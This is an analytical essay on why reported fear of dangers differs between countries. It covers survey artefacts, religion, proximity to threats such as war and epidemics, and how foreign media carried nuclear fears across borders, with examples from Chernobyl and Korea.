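The Dutch and the Finns report less fear than others, but this doesn't seem to be because they are less willing to admit it to an interviewer. Treisman used an index of how far a culture expects men to be tough, and found that people in more "masculine" countries reported slightly more fear, though the relationship was not statistically significant. He also used a survey that asked students in 32 countries when it is proper to show emotion. In the ten countries that also had 2005 fear scores, people reported more fear where the norms discouraged showing emotion. Translation doesn't seem to explain the gaps either. If the Dutch word for "afraid" had been too strong, few Dutch people would have admitted to any fear, but 75 percent said they were afraid of organised crime.

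These checks are reasonable evidence against embarrassment as the main explanation, but weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing. Respondents to the 2000 and 2002 surveys could answer "afraid" for each of ten dangers in a row, and many said they were afraid of all ten or of none. Treisman took this to mean that the list could not distinguish among the most fearful people or among the least fearful. But respondents who kept repeating one answer out of habit would have produced the same pattern.

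He also checked his scores against the results of a questionnaire about bodily injury, illness and death that psychologists had given to students in 11 countries. The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.93, which is encouraging, but each comparison covered only six or seven countries.

### Religion and other possible causes

Treisman tested 18 possible causes of general fearfulness, including income, years of war, teaching styles and state ownership of television. Religion gave the most consistent results. A country's dominant religion accounted for 20 to 45 percent of the variation, depending on the survey. Orthodox countries were the most fearful, followed by Catholic and then Protestant ones. But Greece was the only Orthodox country in three of the four surveys, and Greece and Cyprus were the only two in the fourth.

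Treisman suspected that belief in Hell makes death more frightening and belief in Heaven makes it less so. In the 2005 data, fear correlated at 0.54 with the share of people who believed in Hell. Belief in Heaven was also associated with slightly more fear, and with less only after he controlled for belief in Hell. The two beliefs correlated at 0.93, so any separate effect of belief in Heaven depends heavily on a few countries, such as Ireland, where far more people believed in Heaven than in Hell. In the Asia Europe Survey, belief in Hell on its own had almost no relationship with fear, and fear did not generally differ between denominations once he controlled for country. Treisman suggests that a religious tradition may shape a whole national culture, including the people who don't follow it. This is possible but hard to test with so few countries.

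A history of authoritarian rule predicted fear even better at first, accounting by itself for 71 percent of the variation in 2000. Greece, Spain, Portugal and East Germany had all been dictatorships at some point since 1960. The relationship weakened or disappeared in the surveys that included Slovakia, Estonia and China, which had similar histories but not much fear. The religious results might weaken in the same way with another 20 countries.

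With 18 candidates and the usual 5 percent threshold, about one would appear to matter by chance in each survey even if none did. Treisman gave more weight to results that recurred across surveys, but the surveys had many countries in common. He described the religious explanation as a conjecture. A brief notice on Econlib credited him with taking a risk but complained of "an unusually high ratio of speculation to data". That criticism seems fair for his discussion of causes, but less so for his finding that many fears occur together.

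In 2000, people were more fearful in countries where trust in the authorities was lower. The correlation between trust and fear was about −0.5 across countries but only −0.1 among individuals. *A Cross-National Multilevel Analysis of Fear of Crime*, which covers 47,996 people in 36 countries, similarly reports that confidence in government was related to fear of crime mainly through differences between countries. Something else about low-trust countries may make people afraid, whether or not they personally distrust the government.

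### Risk ratings and cultural theory

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed another way to compare countries, called the psychometric approach. Participants rate how risky many hazards are, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, and then rate each hazard on qualities such as whether people choose to be exposed to it and whether it could kill many people at once. Most of these qualities can be combined into two dimensions: how much people dread a hazard and how unknown it seems.

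In *Risk Perception in Poland*, Goszczynska, Tyszka and Slovic (1990) put such questions to 140 Poles and compared the answers with earlier American, Hungarian and Norwegian results. The average rating for 27 hazards, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 46.1 in the United States, 38.1 in Poland, 32.4 in Norway and 27.7 in Hungary. People in different countries agreed fairly well about which hazards were worse. The correlation was 0.87 between the Polish and American ratings, but only 0.56 between the Norwegian and Hungarian ratings.

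The researchers thought that people in a large country have more accidents to hear about and remember, which would put the United States first in the ratings and Poland second. Hungary has more people than Norway, so it should have come third, but it ranked lower. The researchers attributed this to censorship, since the Hungarian press reported few accidents at home, whereas Poles had an independent Catholic press and underground newspapers. A Soviet study found even lower ratings than in Hungary, which is consistent with this. Still, a handful of countries is weak evidence for these explanations, especially since the Polish participants were mostly professionals and technicians from two regions. Boholm (1998), in *Comparative studies of risk perception*, reviewed twenty years of such research and concluded that both its theory and its methods needed refining.

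In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people pay attention to the dangers that fit their view of how society should work. Later researchers sorted these views into four types: hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. An egalitarian, for example, might fear nuclear power because large companies and remote experts control it, while an individualist might see the same reactor as a useful product. This cultural theory is mainly about which dangers people fear, so it would not by itself explain why people in one country are more afraid of everything than people in another.

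Tests have found only weak support for cultural theory. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, measured the four outlooks in 1,022 French people and compared them with perceptions of 20 social and environmental risks. The correlations were statistically significant but very weak. The questionnaire may have measured the outlooks badly, and a test within France can't rule out cultural differences between France and Poland. But attributing a national fear to culture requires evidence of the cultural difference besides the fear itself. Slovic's approach also leaves most of the variation between individuals unexplained. A risk researcher writing in Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* said it explains only about 20 percent.

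### Subtracting a country's average worry

A researcher can allow for general fearfulness without knowing its cause. The procedure is to choose several other dangers from the same survey, average the share of people afraid of them in each country, and subtract that average from the share afraid of the threat in question:

excess fear = fear of the threat − average fear of the other dangers

The survey questions about the other dangers should offer the same answer options, and none of those dangers should be a near-duplicate of the threat being studied. Fear of world war correlated at 0.97 with fear of nuclear conflict, so if a researcher studying fear of world war included nuclear conflict in the average, they would subtract much of what they want to study. The example below uses Treisman's figures for 2000, with nuclear accidents, terrorism, organised crime and epidemics as the other dangers.

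| Country | Afraid of world war (%) | Average of four other dangers (%) | Excess fear (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 76 | 86.0 | −10.0 |
| Netherlands | 25 | 62.5 | −37.5 |
| Britain | 51 | 68.5 | −17.5 |
| France | 35 | 75.3 | −40.3 |

The numbers are negative only because people everywhere feared world war less than the other four dangers. The relevant comparison is between countries. The gap between Portugal and the Netherlands shrinks from 51 points to 27.5, so nearly half of it reflects a general difference in reported fear. General fearfulness explains none of the gap between Britain and France, which grows from 16 points to about 23 because the French were less afraid of world war than the British but more afraid of the other dangers.

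Across all 15 countries, each extra point on the four-danger average went with about 1.43 extra points of fear of world war, whereas subtraction assumes one extra point. Portugal's average was 23.5 points above the Dutch one, which predicts a gap of about 34 points in fear of world war and leaves only 17 unexplained. Regression is a better way to make this adjustment when there are data for 15 or more countries. A researcher comparing only two countries can't estimate the multiplier, and so should treat the simple subtraction as approximate.

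In other cases a national difference almost disappears. Goszczynska and colleagues' figures imply that Americans rated the risk from nuclear weapons at 77.8 and Norwegians at 62.5. Their average ratings for the other hazards, excluding warfare, were about 43.6 and 29.9. Subtracting these averages leaves 34.2 and 32.6, so almost none of the difference is specific to nuclear weapons. By contrast, Polish and Hungarian ratings of nuclear weapons were 44 points apart, and a gap of about 37 points remains after the same subtraction.

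The method also works for changes over time. In France, fear of world war rose by 15 points between the Eurobarometer surveys of 2000 and 2002, conducted before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear of the other four dangers fell there by about 3 points on average, so the rise was specific to world war and not part of a general increase in fear.

A more recent example comes from Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats*, for which pollsters asked people in 25 countries in spring 2025 whether each of five dangers was a major threat to their country. The Mail & Guardian gives the medians across countries as 72 percent for false information online, 69 percent for terrorism and 60 percent for infectious disease. Reporterzy.info's *Disinformation ranks above terrorism as global threat* gives the Polish figures as 85, 59 and 60 percent. Poles were no more likely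 than people elsewhere to call disease a major threat and less likely to call terrorism one, so their concern about false information probably has its own cause. However, this comparison relies on only two other dangers, and a recent bombing or outbreak could easily distort an average of so few.

Subtracting fear of other dangers also removes any response style that affects all the answers equally, which is useful when the only aim is to isolate fear of one threat. It works less well when nearly everyone is afraid. If 95 percent of a country's people fear the other dangers, the share who fear the threat can be at most 5 points higher, however alarming it is.

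Subtracting a country's average fear across threats can also remove too much. A government that censors all bad news may lower fear of nuclear war along with fear of train crashes, as may have happened in Hungary, and a frightening war next door may make people more nervous about everything. Both change the average, so subtracting it hides part of their effect. Researchers should therefore report the figures before and after subtraction, and look for reasons why the average is high or low.

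## Testing whether nearness to the danger raises fear

If people in one country are unusually afraid of a threat, even allowing for their general fearfulness, the obvious explanation is that they are close to it. The evidence that nearness raises fear is fairly good in comparisons of people within a country, but much weaker in comparisons between countries.

### Four kinds of proximity

Distance, time, personal experience and involvement each need their own measure.

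| Kind of proximity | Possible measure for a war | Possible measure for an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Kilometres from people's homes to the border or a likely target | Cases per million in the respondent's district |
| Time | Years since the last attack, or how soon people expect one | Weeks since the first local case |
| Personal experience | Share of people who lived through an attack or have relatives who did | Share who have had the disease or know someone who has |
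| Involvement | Whether the government is a party to the dispute | Whether the outbreak began on the country's own farms or in its laboratories |

Distance in kilometres does not always show how near a danger is, since fallout from Chernobyl reached places far from the reactor. South Korea shows how much the four kinds of nearness can differ within one country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Koreans are surprisingly blase about civil defense. Why?* (2017), about half the population lives within an hour's drive of the North Korean border. But the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953, so few South Koreans remember it. Their government is one of the main parties to the dispute, so the country is very near in involvement.

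### How proximity could raise or lower fear

A nearby danger should raise more fear because people can picture it more easily and it threatens their own homes and families. But a close example can also reassure people. In *A study of COVID-19 vaccination in the US and Asia*, Americans who had seen a severe case in the media put their chance of infection at 47 percent on average, compared with 44 percent among those who had seen no case and 40 percent among those who had seen a mild one. The differences are small, and people partly choose what they watch, but the results suggest that perceived risk depends on how severe a case people see as well as whether they see one.

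Habituation, a sense of control and denial could each make people near a danger calmer, but they lead to different predictions. If people are habituated, each missile test should frighten them less than the one before. If they feel in control, their calm should last only as long as they trust an ally, a government or a health service. People in denial avoid thinking about the danger, so they should rarely mention it in answer to an open question but become upset when an interviewer brings it up. Habituated people should stay calm in both cases.

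### COVID-19 and climate change

Dryhurst, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 around the world*, surveyed 6,991 people in ten countries between mid-March and mid-April 2020. They combined six questions about worry, likelihood and seriousness into an index of perceived risk. People who had caught the virus, or thought they might have, scored about 0.39 standard deviations higher than others, after adjustment for age, values, trust and other characteristics. The difference was statistically significant in all ten countries, ranging from 0.23 in Sweden to 0.61 in the United States.

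It is less clear that experience caused the higher scores. Many countries did not test people at low risk, so the researchers also counted suspected infections. Worried people with a cough are more likely than relaxed people to suspect COVID-19. Experience also explained only about 2 percent of the variation in perceived risk, compared with about 5 percent for individualistic views, such as the belief that government interferes too much in people's lives.

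Other surveys gave mixed results. *Perceived risk of infection and death from COVID-19 among community members*, which covers ten low- and middle-income countries, reports that people who knew someone with the disease thought themselves more likely to catch it. In the vaccination study, Americans who had never been diagnosed put their chance of infection at 32 percent, while those who had been very seriously ill put it at 56 percent. The relationship was also significant in mainland China, but not in Taiwan, Malaysia, Indonesia or India. Taiwan had very few cases in 2020, so the survey could easily have missed an effect there.

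For climate change, the importance of experience seems to depend on the region. Lee and colleagues (2015) used polls from 119 countries to find what best predicted whether people saw climate change as a threat. The best predictor in Europe and Latin America was understanding that humans cause climate change, while in many African and Asian countries it was noticing a change in local temperatures. Carbon Brief's *Where in the world is most and least aware of climate change* quotes a polling analyst, Leo Barasi, who thought the first result trivial because it doesn't explain why some people understand the causes. The temperature result has a similar weakness, because people who already worry about climate change may be more likely to notice a hot summer. Weather records would therefore be a better measure of proximity than people's impressions.

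### From individuals to countries

Experience of a threat seems to make individuals more worried, but the countries with the worst outbreaks were not always the most worried. Italy, the pandemic's first European epicentre, ranked eighth for concern among Dryhurst and colleagues' ten countries, according to the University of Cambridge's *UK public most concerned about coronavirus*. Britain ranked first and South Korea last. In *Cross-cultural comparison of nudging effects for environmental protection*, the United States had the most cases and the highest perceived risk of three countries, but perceived risk was higher in Japan than in Canada, even though Japan had by far the fewest cases. Worry about swine flu in 2009 tended to be higher where infection rates were lower.

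The individual effect was too small to explain much of the difference between countries. The share of people with direct experience ranged from 9 to 28 percent. Multiplying that 19-point gap by the individual effect of 0.39 standard deviations gives 0.07 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the seven-point index. The actual gap between the highest and lowest countries was 0.67 points, more than nine times as large. An outbreak might still frighten a whole country, including people who never catch the disease, but comparing infected and uninfected people within that country would not show this.

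Experience of a danger can go with more fear within each country but less fear when countries are compared. Suppose that 10 percent of people in country A and 30 percent in country B have had a disease. In A, 80 percent of those who have had it are worried, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. In B, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. In both countries, worry is 20 percentage points more common among people who have had the disease. But overall, 62 percent of people are worried in A and only 46 percent in B, perhaps because B has better hospitals.

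Someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that catching the disease makes people less worried. The mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between the individuals in them is called the ecological fallacy. The reverse inference is just as unsafe, because an effect found between individuals may not appear between countries. Explaining a national difference in fear by the fact that frightened people tend to have had a bad experience relies on this reverse inference.

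### Europe after the invasion of Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the public health researcher Abanoub Riad noticed anxiety about nuclear war spreading across much of eastern Europe. He and his colleagues surveyed almost 600 university students in Czechia. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* reports that about 40 percent felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war and thought it very possible in their lifetimes.

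The survey had no comparison group farther from the war and no results from before the invasion, so it cannot show that proximity made the students anxious. More than half of the Californian students surveyed in 1983 expected a nuclear war in their lifetimes, though they lived far from any likely front. In Czechia, general anxiety was higher among students who followed the news more often, and students with more general anxiety and depression were more anxious about nuclear war. Riad warns against treating these relationships as causal.

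News can also spread fear far from where an event happens. The psychologist E. Alison Holman and her colleagues studied Americans who had watched more than four hours of television a day about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the early weeks of the Iraq War. These viewers had symptoms of post-traumatic stress for two to three years afterwards, although most of them lived nowhere near either event.

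The evidence on nearness in time is better because researchers questioned the same 397 Italians in March, May and July 2022. Participants rated how worried, afraid and nervous they were about a nuclear world war, and how probable they thought one was. Worry fell sharply between March and May and then more slowly, while perceived likelihood fell steadily. But when participants imagined such a war, their feelings stayed almost as negative as before. If they had got used to the idea, imagining it should have become noticeably less unpleasant. It seems more likely that they still dreaded nuclear war but no longer thought it so close.

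Even so, several things changed at once. Official nuclear threats became less intense after March, and the war largely disappeared from the front pages. The researchers ran the same search of 22 Italian news outlets for the fortnight before each survey and collected 921 relevant headlines before the first, 355 before the second and 127 before the third. The participants were also young, averaging 28 years old. The first survey probably missed the peak of alarm, because Italian searches for "nuclear war" peaked on 24 February and had roughly halved by the time it began.

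*Nuclear fear and anxiety* (Wertsch, 2025) describes a similar pattern over a longer period, with nuclear anxiety rising in 1962, in the 1980s and again in 2022. After the invasion, traffic to NUKEMAP, a website that shows what a nuclear explosion would do to a chosen place, rose to 20 times its normal level and then fell. This is consistent with fear jumping when a threat comes near and then fading. But website traffic measures attention, and people may stop visiting once they have seen the map for their own city, even if they are still afraid.

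### South Korea, Japan and the United States

South Korea is the usual example of people living calmly beside a danger. In a joint newspaper poll reported by UPI (2018), 53 percent of South Koreans felt threatened by North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, compared with 82 percent of Japanese, the opposite of what distance alone would predict.

Habituation is a popular explanation. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Dousing South Korea's nuclear desires* argues that younger South Koreans find the same threat less frightening because they have grown up with many North Korean provocations. People who lived through the Korean War overestimate the chance of another. Living through the war may therefore raise fear among older people while habituation lowers it among younger people, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

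Fear in South Korea has not declined steadily, so habituation is not the whole explanation. Gallup found that 43 percent of South Koreans felt seriously threatened in June 2006. The joint newspaper poll, which asked a different question, put the figure at 72.4 percent in 2017 and 53 percent in 2018. The Japanese figure fell from 89 to 82 percent over the same year, so the gap between the countries grew from about 17 points to 29. Distance cannot explain that change because it stayed the same, and a year is a short time for South Koreans to become much more habituated to a danger they had lived with for decades. A better explanation is the April 2018 summit between the leaders of the two Koreas, which may have reassured South Koreans more than the Japanese because South Korea's own president was doing the negotiating.

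Many calm South Koreans also feel protected by the alliance with the United States, which keeps nearly 30,000 troops in the country, the news agency AP reported in 2024. Others sounded resigned, including a pastor in Seoul who told AP that there was "nowhere to hide or go". Trust and resignation could produce the same answer in a poll, but only people who trust the alliance should become more afraid if American troops leave.

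Some South Koreans may not think that North Korea's nuclear weapons are meant for them. International Policy Digest's *How Often do South Koreans Think about North Korea?* suggests that they see the nuclear programme as a way to deter the United States. If so, the threat involves Americans more directly, even though they live much farther away. The share of Americans who called the programme a critical threat rose from 55 percent in 2015 to 75 percent in July 2017, according to the Korea Economic Institute. The institute contrasts this with South Korean polls in which most people did not expect the North to start a war. But those polls asked about likelihood, and someone can consider a weapon a critical threat without expecting an attack.

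South Koreans look much less calm when pollsters ask about their feelings. Asia Business Daily's *Asan Institute for Policy Studies Poll Results* describes a 2020 survey in which 53 percent thought war with the North unlikely, but 68 percent felt anxious about the security situation. If South Koreans also rarely think about North Korea unprompted, as International Policy Digest claims, this pattern fits denial better than habituation, but it also fits people who are busy with other things and answer honestly when asked.

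Behaviour is not a reliable guide to fear either. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea threats?* reports that South Korea's air-raid drills, once held nearly every month, became less frequent in the late 1990s and then almost disappeared. The sociologist Shin Gi-wook worried that people had become lax. But the government schedules the drills, and stopping them removes a regular reminder of the danger, so their decline could have helped cause public calm as well as resulted from it.

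Nuclear power stations could test habituation better, because their neighbours may live beside the same hazard for decades. In research on nuclear anxiety described by the Association for Psychological Science, students who had grown up near power plants, including some Czechs and Japanese, seemed more sensitive to the nuclear threat. This goes against habituation, but it is only a passing result about students. If a survey did find that a plant's neighbours were unusually calm, the reason might be that the most frightened people had already moved away, or that many of those who stayed worked there. A researcher would need to question people before the plant opened and follow them afterwards, including those who left.

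### Checking fear of attack against a map

The polling company Nira Data runs a yearly survey, the *Democracy Perception Index*, that allows comparison of many more countries. The *Democracy Perception Index 2025* (2025) asks people how concerned they are that another country might soon attack theirs. Respondents choose from five answers, and the index counts those who are very or extremely concerned.

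In spring 2026, while American and Israeli forces were active in Iran, the pollsters questioned 94,146 people in 98 countries. Aris (2026) reports in *A world more afraid* that concern was highest in Ukraine, Georgia and Lebanon, which had all experienced recent attacks or military threats. It was notably low in the United States, China, Sweden, Finland and Norway. Comparing the countries around Russia shows how well different kinds of nearness fit these results.

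| Country | Fear of attack in 2026 | Land border with Russia | Invaded by Russia since 2000 | NATO member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Among the three highest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Georgia | Among the three highest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finland | Low | Yes | No | Yes |
| Norway | Low | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sweden | Low | No | No | Yes |
| China | Low | Yes | No | No |

A border with Russia is a poor predictor of fear, since the countries that have one include both the most and the least afraid. Recent invasion fits the level of fear in all six cases, and NATO membership fits it in all but China, a nuclear power where people may not answer candidly. Aris attributes Nordic calm partly to geographic security and partly to confidence in NATO. The second explanation is more plausible, since geographic security can hardly explain calm in Finland, which has a border with Russia more than 1,300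 kilometres long.

Comparing these six countries cannot show whether experience of invasion or lack of allies matters more, because Ukraine and Georgia have both and the Nordic countries have neither. Poland and Lithuania would be more informative, since they are NATO members that border Russia and have a long history of Russian rule. If people there were as calm as Finns, it would suggest that the alliance reassures people despite such a history.

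The Nordic results may also have little to do with Russia. Finland ranked lowest of 15 countries for general fearfulness in Treisman's 2000 index, so Finns might report little concern about an attack wherever they lived. They might also say "moderately concerned" where others would say "very concerned", and their answers would not count towards the score. A low score also doesn't mean that people are ignoring the danger. Sweden and Norway were among the strongest supporters of higher defence spending in 2026, and willingness to fight had risen in both.

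Distance is even less useful for explaining changes in concern. The Philippines had one of the three highest levels of concern in 2025 but one of the largest falls by 2026. Over the same year, concern rose especially fast in Lebanon, Iraq, the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. The United States had gone to war with Iran while its distance from the country stayed the same, so involvement seems to explain the American increase. Concern in the United States was still low by world standards.

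### How to state and test a proximity claim

A researcher could use the following method to test whether living closer to Russia makes Finns more afraid of an attack than Swedes are.

1. Specify the kind of proximity and measure it before looking at any data on fear. Here it is distance, so the measure might be kilometres from each respondent's home to the Russian border. Finland fought the Soviet Union in the 1940s and Sweden did not, so experience needs a separate measure.
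2. Specify which measure of fear should respond, in which direction and when. For example, worry might rise within a month of a border incident and lose half of that rise within a year.
3. Choose countries that differ in that kind of proximity and resemble each other in the rest. Finland and Sweden are a reasonable pair because both are rich Nordic countries that joined NATO after the 2022 invasion.
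4. Ask the same people about several unrelated dangers, and report the gap before and after subtracting their average fear of those dangers.
5. Compare people within each country as well. If Finns near the border are no more worried than Finns in the west, distance is unlikely to explain a gap with Sweden. If they are calmer, check whether frightened people have moved away.
6. Look for a sudden change in proximity, and compare the change in fear with that in a country it affected less. Between 2017 and 2018, the share who felt threatened by North Korea fell by 19 points in South Korea and 7 in Japan. The difference of 12 points is a rough estimate of how much more the events of that year reassured South Koreans.
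7. Decide in advance what would count against the claim. If Finns turn out to be no more worried than Swedes after step 4, the researcher should not rescue the claim by saying that Finns must have got used to the danger.

With data from many countries, a researcher can estimate the individual and national effects together:

fear = a + b₁ × (person's proximity − country's average proximity) + b₂ × country's average proximity + error

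The coefficient b₁ shows whether, within a country, people nearer to the threat are more afraid, and b₂ shows whether nearer countries are more afraid. The error has one part that everyone in a country shares and another that varies from person to person. Only b₂ directly concerns differences between countries, and it is much harder to estimate, because a survey of 7,000 people in ten countries still provides only ten national averages. Dryhurst and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 25 countries for such models, so they analysed each of their ten countries separately.

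## Testing whether fear is imported through foreign sources

Very few people have been near a nuclear explosion or a serious reactor accident, so most of what people know about these dangers comes from others. If those sources are foreign, people's fear may depend less on where they live than on whose news they follow. Historians have shown that stories and pictures about nuclear dangers constantly crossed borders, but there is much less evidence that fear spread with them.

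If fear is imported through foreign sources, it should follow the source country's coverage in timing and content. It should also be stronger among people who use the foreign source than among those who don't, and it should differ between regions of one country that follow media in different languages.

### How news of a danger crosses a border

A foreign report about a danger starts with journalists or experts in the source country, who decide that the danger is worth describing and choose the words. An editor elsewhere decides whether to use the report, and may shorten it, translate it or give it a new headline. Readers then decide whether to believe it. Fear can grow or shrink at every stage, so the same story may alarm one public more than another.

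News agencies such as AP and Reuters sell the same report to many newspapers and broadcasters. A newspaper with no correspondent near an event usually has to rely on them. To measure this dependence, a researcher can count the articles about a threat that credit a foreign agency, then compare the remaining articles with the agencies' text, because editors often leave out the credit. If 40 of 100 articles carry a credit and another 25 are mostly agency copy, the newspaper relies on foreign agencies for 65 percent of its articles about the threat.

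A shared language makes foreign stories easier to copy and lets people read the foreign press. On 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the reactor accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, the French weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* revealed that the Bugey nuclear power station had narrowly avoided an accident two years earlier. Swiss newspapers had the story the next day. Domaine public (1986), a weekly published in French-speaking Lausanne, remarked that Swiss dailies had been full of minor nuclear incidents for weeks. It listed seven reports published in less than a fortnight, all about events abroad, three of them about France. But Bugey is in the part of France that borders Geneva, so Swiss editors might have wanted the story even if it had been in another language.

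Translated magazines and imported films affect public fear more slowly. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond Oppenheimer* argues that a single fictional work may do little to change a viewer's beliefs about nuclear weapons, but stories repeated for years across popular media have probably shaped them. Researchers should therefore measure how much foreign material people saw over a long period, not just whether they saw one famous film.

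Foreign broadcasters can reach listeners in their own language even where the government controls every domestic outlet, unless it jams the signal. Experts can also address several countries at once. After 1945, scientists from the United States, Britain, Denmark, Hungary and elsewhere explained the atomic bomb to an international public. Most had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it. The historian Dick van Lente notes in *Nuclear Energy in the Twentieth Century* (Bini and Londero, 2015) that these scientists wrote of humanity as a "we" under threat. They were foreign to most of the people they addressed, although a Dutch reader may not have thought of Albert Einstein as a foreign source.

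### Facts and frames

People can learn a fact from a foreign source without adopting its frame, meaning its account of how bad the danger is, who is to blame and what should follow. Radio Liberty, an American-funded station that broadcast to the Soviet Union, supplied both in its first programme about Chernobyl. According to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl*, listeners heard that radioactivity had risen in parts of Sweden, Finland and Norway, to six times the norm in Norway, and that about 600 workers had left the Swedish nuclear plant at Forsmark. They also heard that "human security is always of great importance in democratic Western countries." A listener could have believed the readings without accepting this claim about the West.

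People who get only facts from foreign sources may be responding sensibly to a danger that their own government has hidden. If they also adopt the sources' interpretation of those facts, their fear may partly reflect another country's politics. A survey can distinguish facts from interpretation by asking both what happened, such as whether radiation rose in Norway, and what it meant, such as whether a similar accident could happen at home.

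After Chernobyl, France seems to have taken up the question of fallout from West Germany but reached its own answer. In Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood a chance*, the researcher Karena Kalmbach says officials across western Europe reacted similarly at first, saying that Chernobyl was too far away to be an immediate danger and that such an accident couldn't happen in their own countries. West Germany's states then gave conflicting advice about such things as fresh salad and playground sand, which started a wide debate about fallout. France's more centralised government didn't give conflicting advice, and the French began to debate fallout after looking at what was happening in West Germany.

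In the second week of May, the head of the French radiation protection service presented maps of the radiation in France. French journalists speculated that the state had misled people to protect its nuclear programme. In France, Chernobyl came to symbolise distrust of central government, and in Germany it came to symbolise the demand to give up nuclear power. It didn't become a symbol in Britain, where protesters had mostly opposed nuclear weapons. The historian Kate Brown, praising Kalmbach's *The Meanings of a Disaster*, found it ironic that the fallout crossed national borders while discussion of it stayed within them.

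Some of the difference between the German and French reactions to Chernobyl may also reflect a difference in actual danger. The Local cites a report from 2000 that put the fallout in Germany at ten times the French level. It also estimated that the average dose in France from Chernobyl was less than a tenth of what people there receive from natural radioactivity in a year.

### What magazines copied and what they changed

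*The Nuclear Age in Popular Media* (2012), edited by van Lente, is the most thorough comparison of what people in different countries could see and read about nuclear dangers. It covers popular illustrated magazines from 1945 to 1965 in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, India and the two Germanys, with roughly a thousand issues read per country. The magazines imitated one another, exchanged items and bought pictures from the same international photo agencies. Van Lente also names press agencies, propaganda campaigns and networks of scientists as channels between countries, but he doesn't estimate in his introduction how much each contributed.

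Copying between countries is sometimes easy to trace. In 1952 the Japanese magazine *Asahigraph* published photographs of people injured at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the American *Life* and the Dutch *Panorama* soon printed them too. Van Lente thinks such pictures probably impressed the horror of nuclear war on millions of people more strongly than earlier written reports had. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the pictures and the size of the audience.

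According to Abe's (2013) review of van Lente's volume, *Panorama* used material from *Life*, another American magazine, the British *Picture Post* and the West German *Stern*. *Life* never turned against nuclear technology, but *Panorama* became strikingly pessimistic from the late 1950s. It dwelt on the health effects of radiation and blurred the line between military and peaceful uses that American officials had spent years insisting on. Their "peaceful atom" campaign, launched by President Eisenhower in 1953, promoted civilian nuclear power through exhibitions, books and a Disney film.

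The *Illustrated Weekly of India* also borrowed from *Life*, and from a British magazine, *Monthly Science News*. But it was strikingly optimistic about nuclear technology even just after the bombing of Japan, and later mentioned the risks of nuclear tests only occasionally. Its readers belonged to the literate fifth of the population, and India's political and scientific elites saw nuclear power as a way to modernise a newly independent country. Dutch and Indian editors both drew on *Life*, but the Dutch gave readers a darker picture, which is good evidence against the idea that copied material always keeps its original framing.

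Magazines in the two Germanys portrayed nuclear technology differently despite their shared language. West Germany's *Stern* concentrated on the military side, including the danger of war, while East Germany's *Neue Berliner Illustrierte* promised a nuclear-powered utopia under socialism. The Soviet *Ogonyok* made similar promises, and ignored the Soviet Union's own nuclear weapons until 1965. The East German editors may have taken their approach from Moscow, but Communist parties in both countries used the press for propaganda, so the two magazines could have resembled each other without any copying.

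This research compares what magazines printed and doesn't measure how afraid their readers were. Abe also points out that van Lente had no statistics to support his claim that people around the world were exposed to similar messages. Even where people saw the same message, they may not have trusted its source. In 1950 the Soviet-backed World Peace Council collected millions of signatures for its Stockholm Appeal against nuclear weapons, but van Lente writes that most people in the West recognised it as Communist propaganda. They could easily have shared the fear behind the appeal while rejecting the organisation that wrote it.

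### Listeners to foreign radio

When a government withholds news of a danger, people who listen to foreign radio may learn of it before their neighbours do. This makes eastern Europe during the Cold War a promising place to compare people who used foreign sources with those who didn't. DW reports that the first hints of a meltdown at Chernobyl came from Sweden, after technicians at Forsmark detected a radioactive cloud on 28 April 1986. At nine that evening, Moscow announced that there had been an accident.

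Radio was an important source of news about Chernobyl in Hungary. *Malfunction*, a Blinken OSA article about Hungarian state radio's silence on the accident, cites surveys from the time in which 40 percent of people usually first heard of events from the radio, compared with 59 percent for Chernobyl. These figures don't show whether foreign stations caused the increase, because they cover all radio, and an urgent story could have raised the share even if everyone had listened to Hungarian stations.

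About a third of urban adults in the Soviet Union listened to Western radio, according to R. Eugene Parta's *Under the Radar*. Parta directed Radio Liberty's research on its Soviet audience for many years, so he had unusual access to the evidence but was also judging his own employer's work. In an earlier study, Parta (2007) found that people sought out Western radio for news missing from the official media and to check what those media did report. Listeners passed on what they heard, so the news reached many people who had not tuned in.

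Listeners also differed from other people in ways that could affect their fear. When Parta sorted urban adults by political outlook, almost 80 percent of those he classed as liberals said they listened, a significantly higher share than in any other group. If a poll had found listeners more afraid of fallout, the broadcasts might have frightened them, or they might already have distrusted the Soviet authorities, which would have given them a reason both to listen and to expect the worst.

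A better test would be to question the same people before and after a broadcast about a danger. In a hypothetical example, the share who are worried rises from 40 to 60 percent among listeners and from 25 to 35 percent among non-listeners. Listeners were more worried to begin with, but the share also rose by 10 points more among them. That difference would understate the broadcast's effect if listeners had told the news to neighbours who hadn't heard it, and overstate the effect if listeners react more strongly to any bad news.

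The end of jamming gave people access to foreign radio without any change in the danger, but Soviet television was changing too. According to the Hoover Institution, which published Parta's 2007 study, Soviet television became more timely and attractive in 1987, partly to compete with foreign stations. By then the authorities had stopped jamming most of them. A rise in fear over those years could therefore have come from either foreign radio or Soviet television. A better test would compare towns where jamming had worked well with towns where people had always been able to hear the broadcasts.

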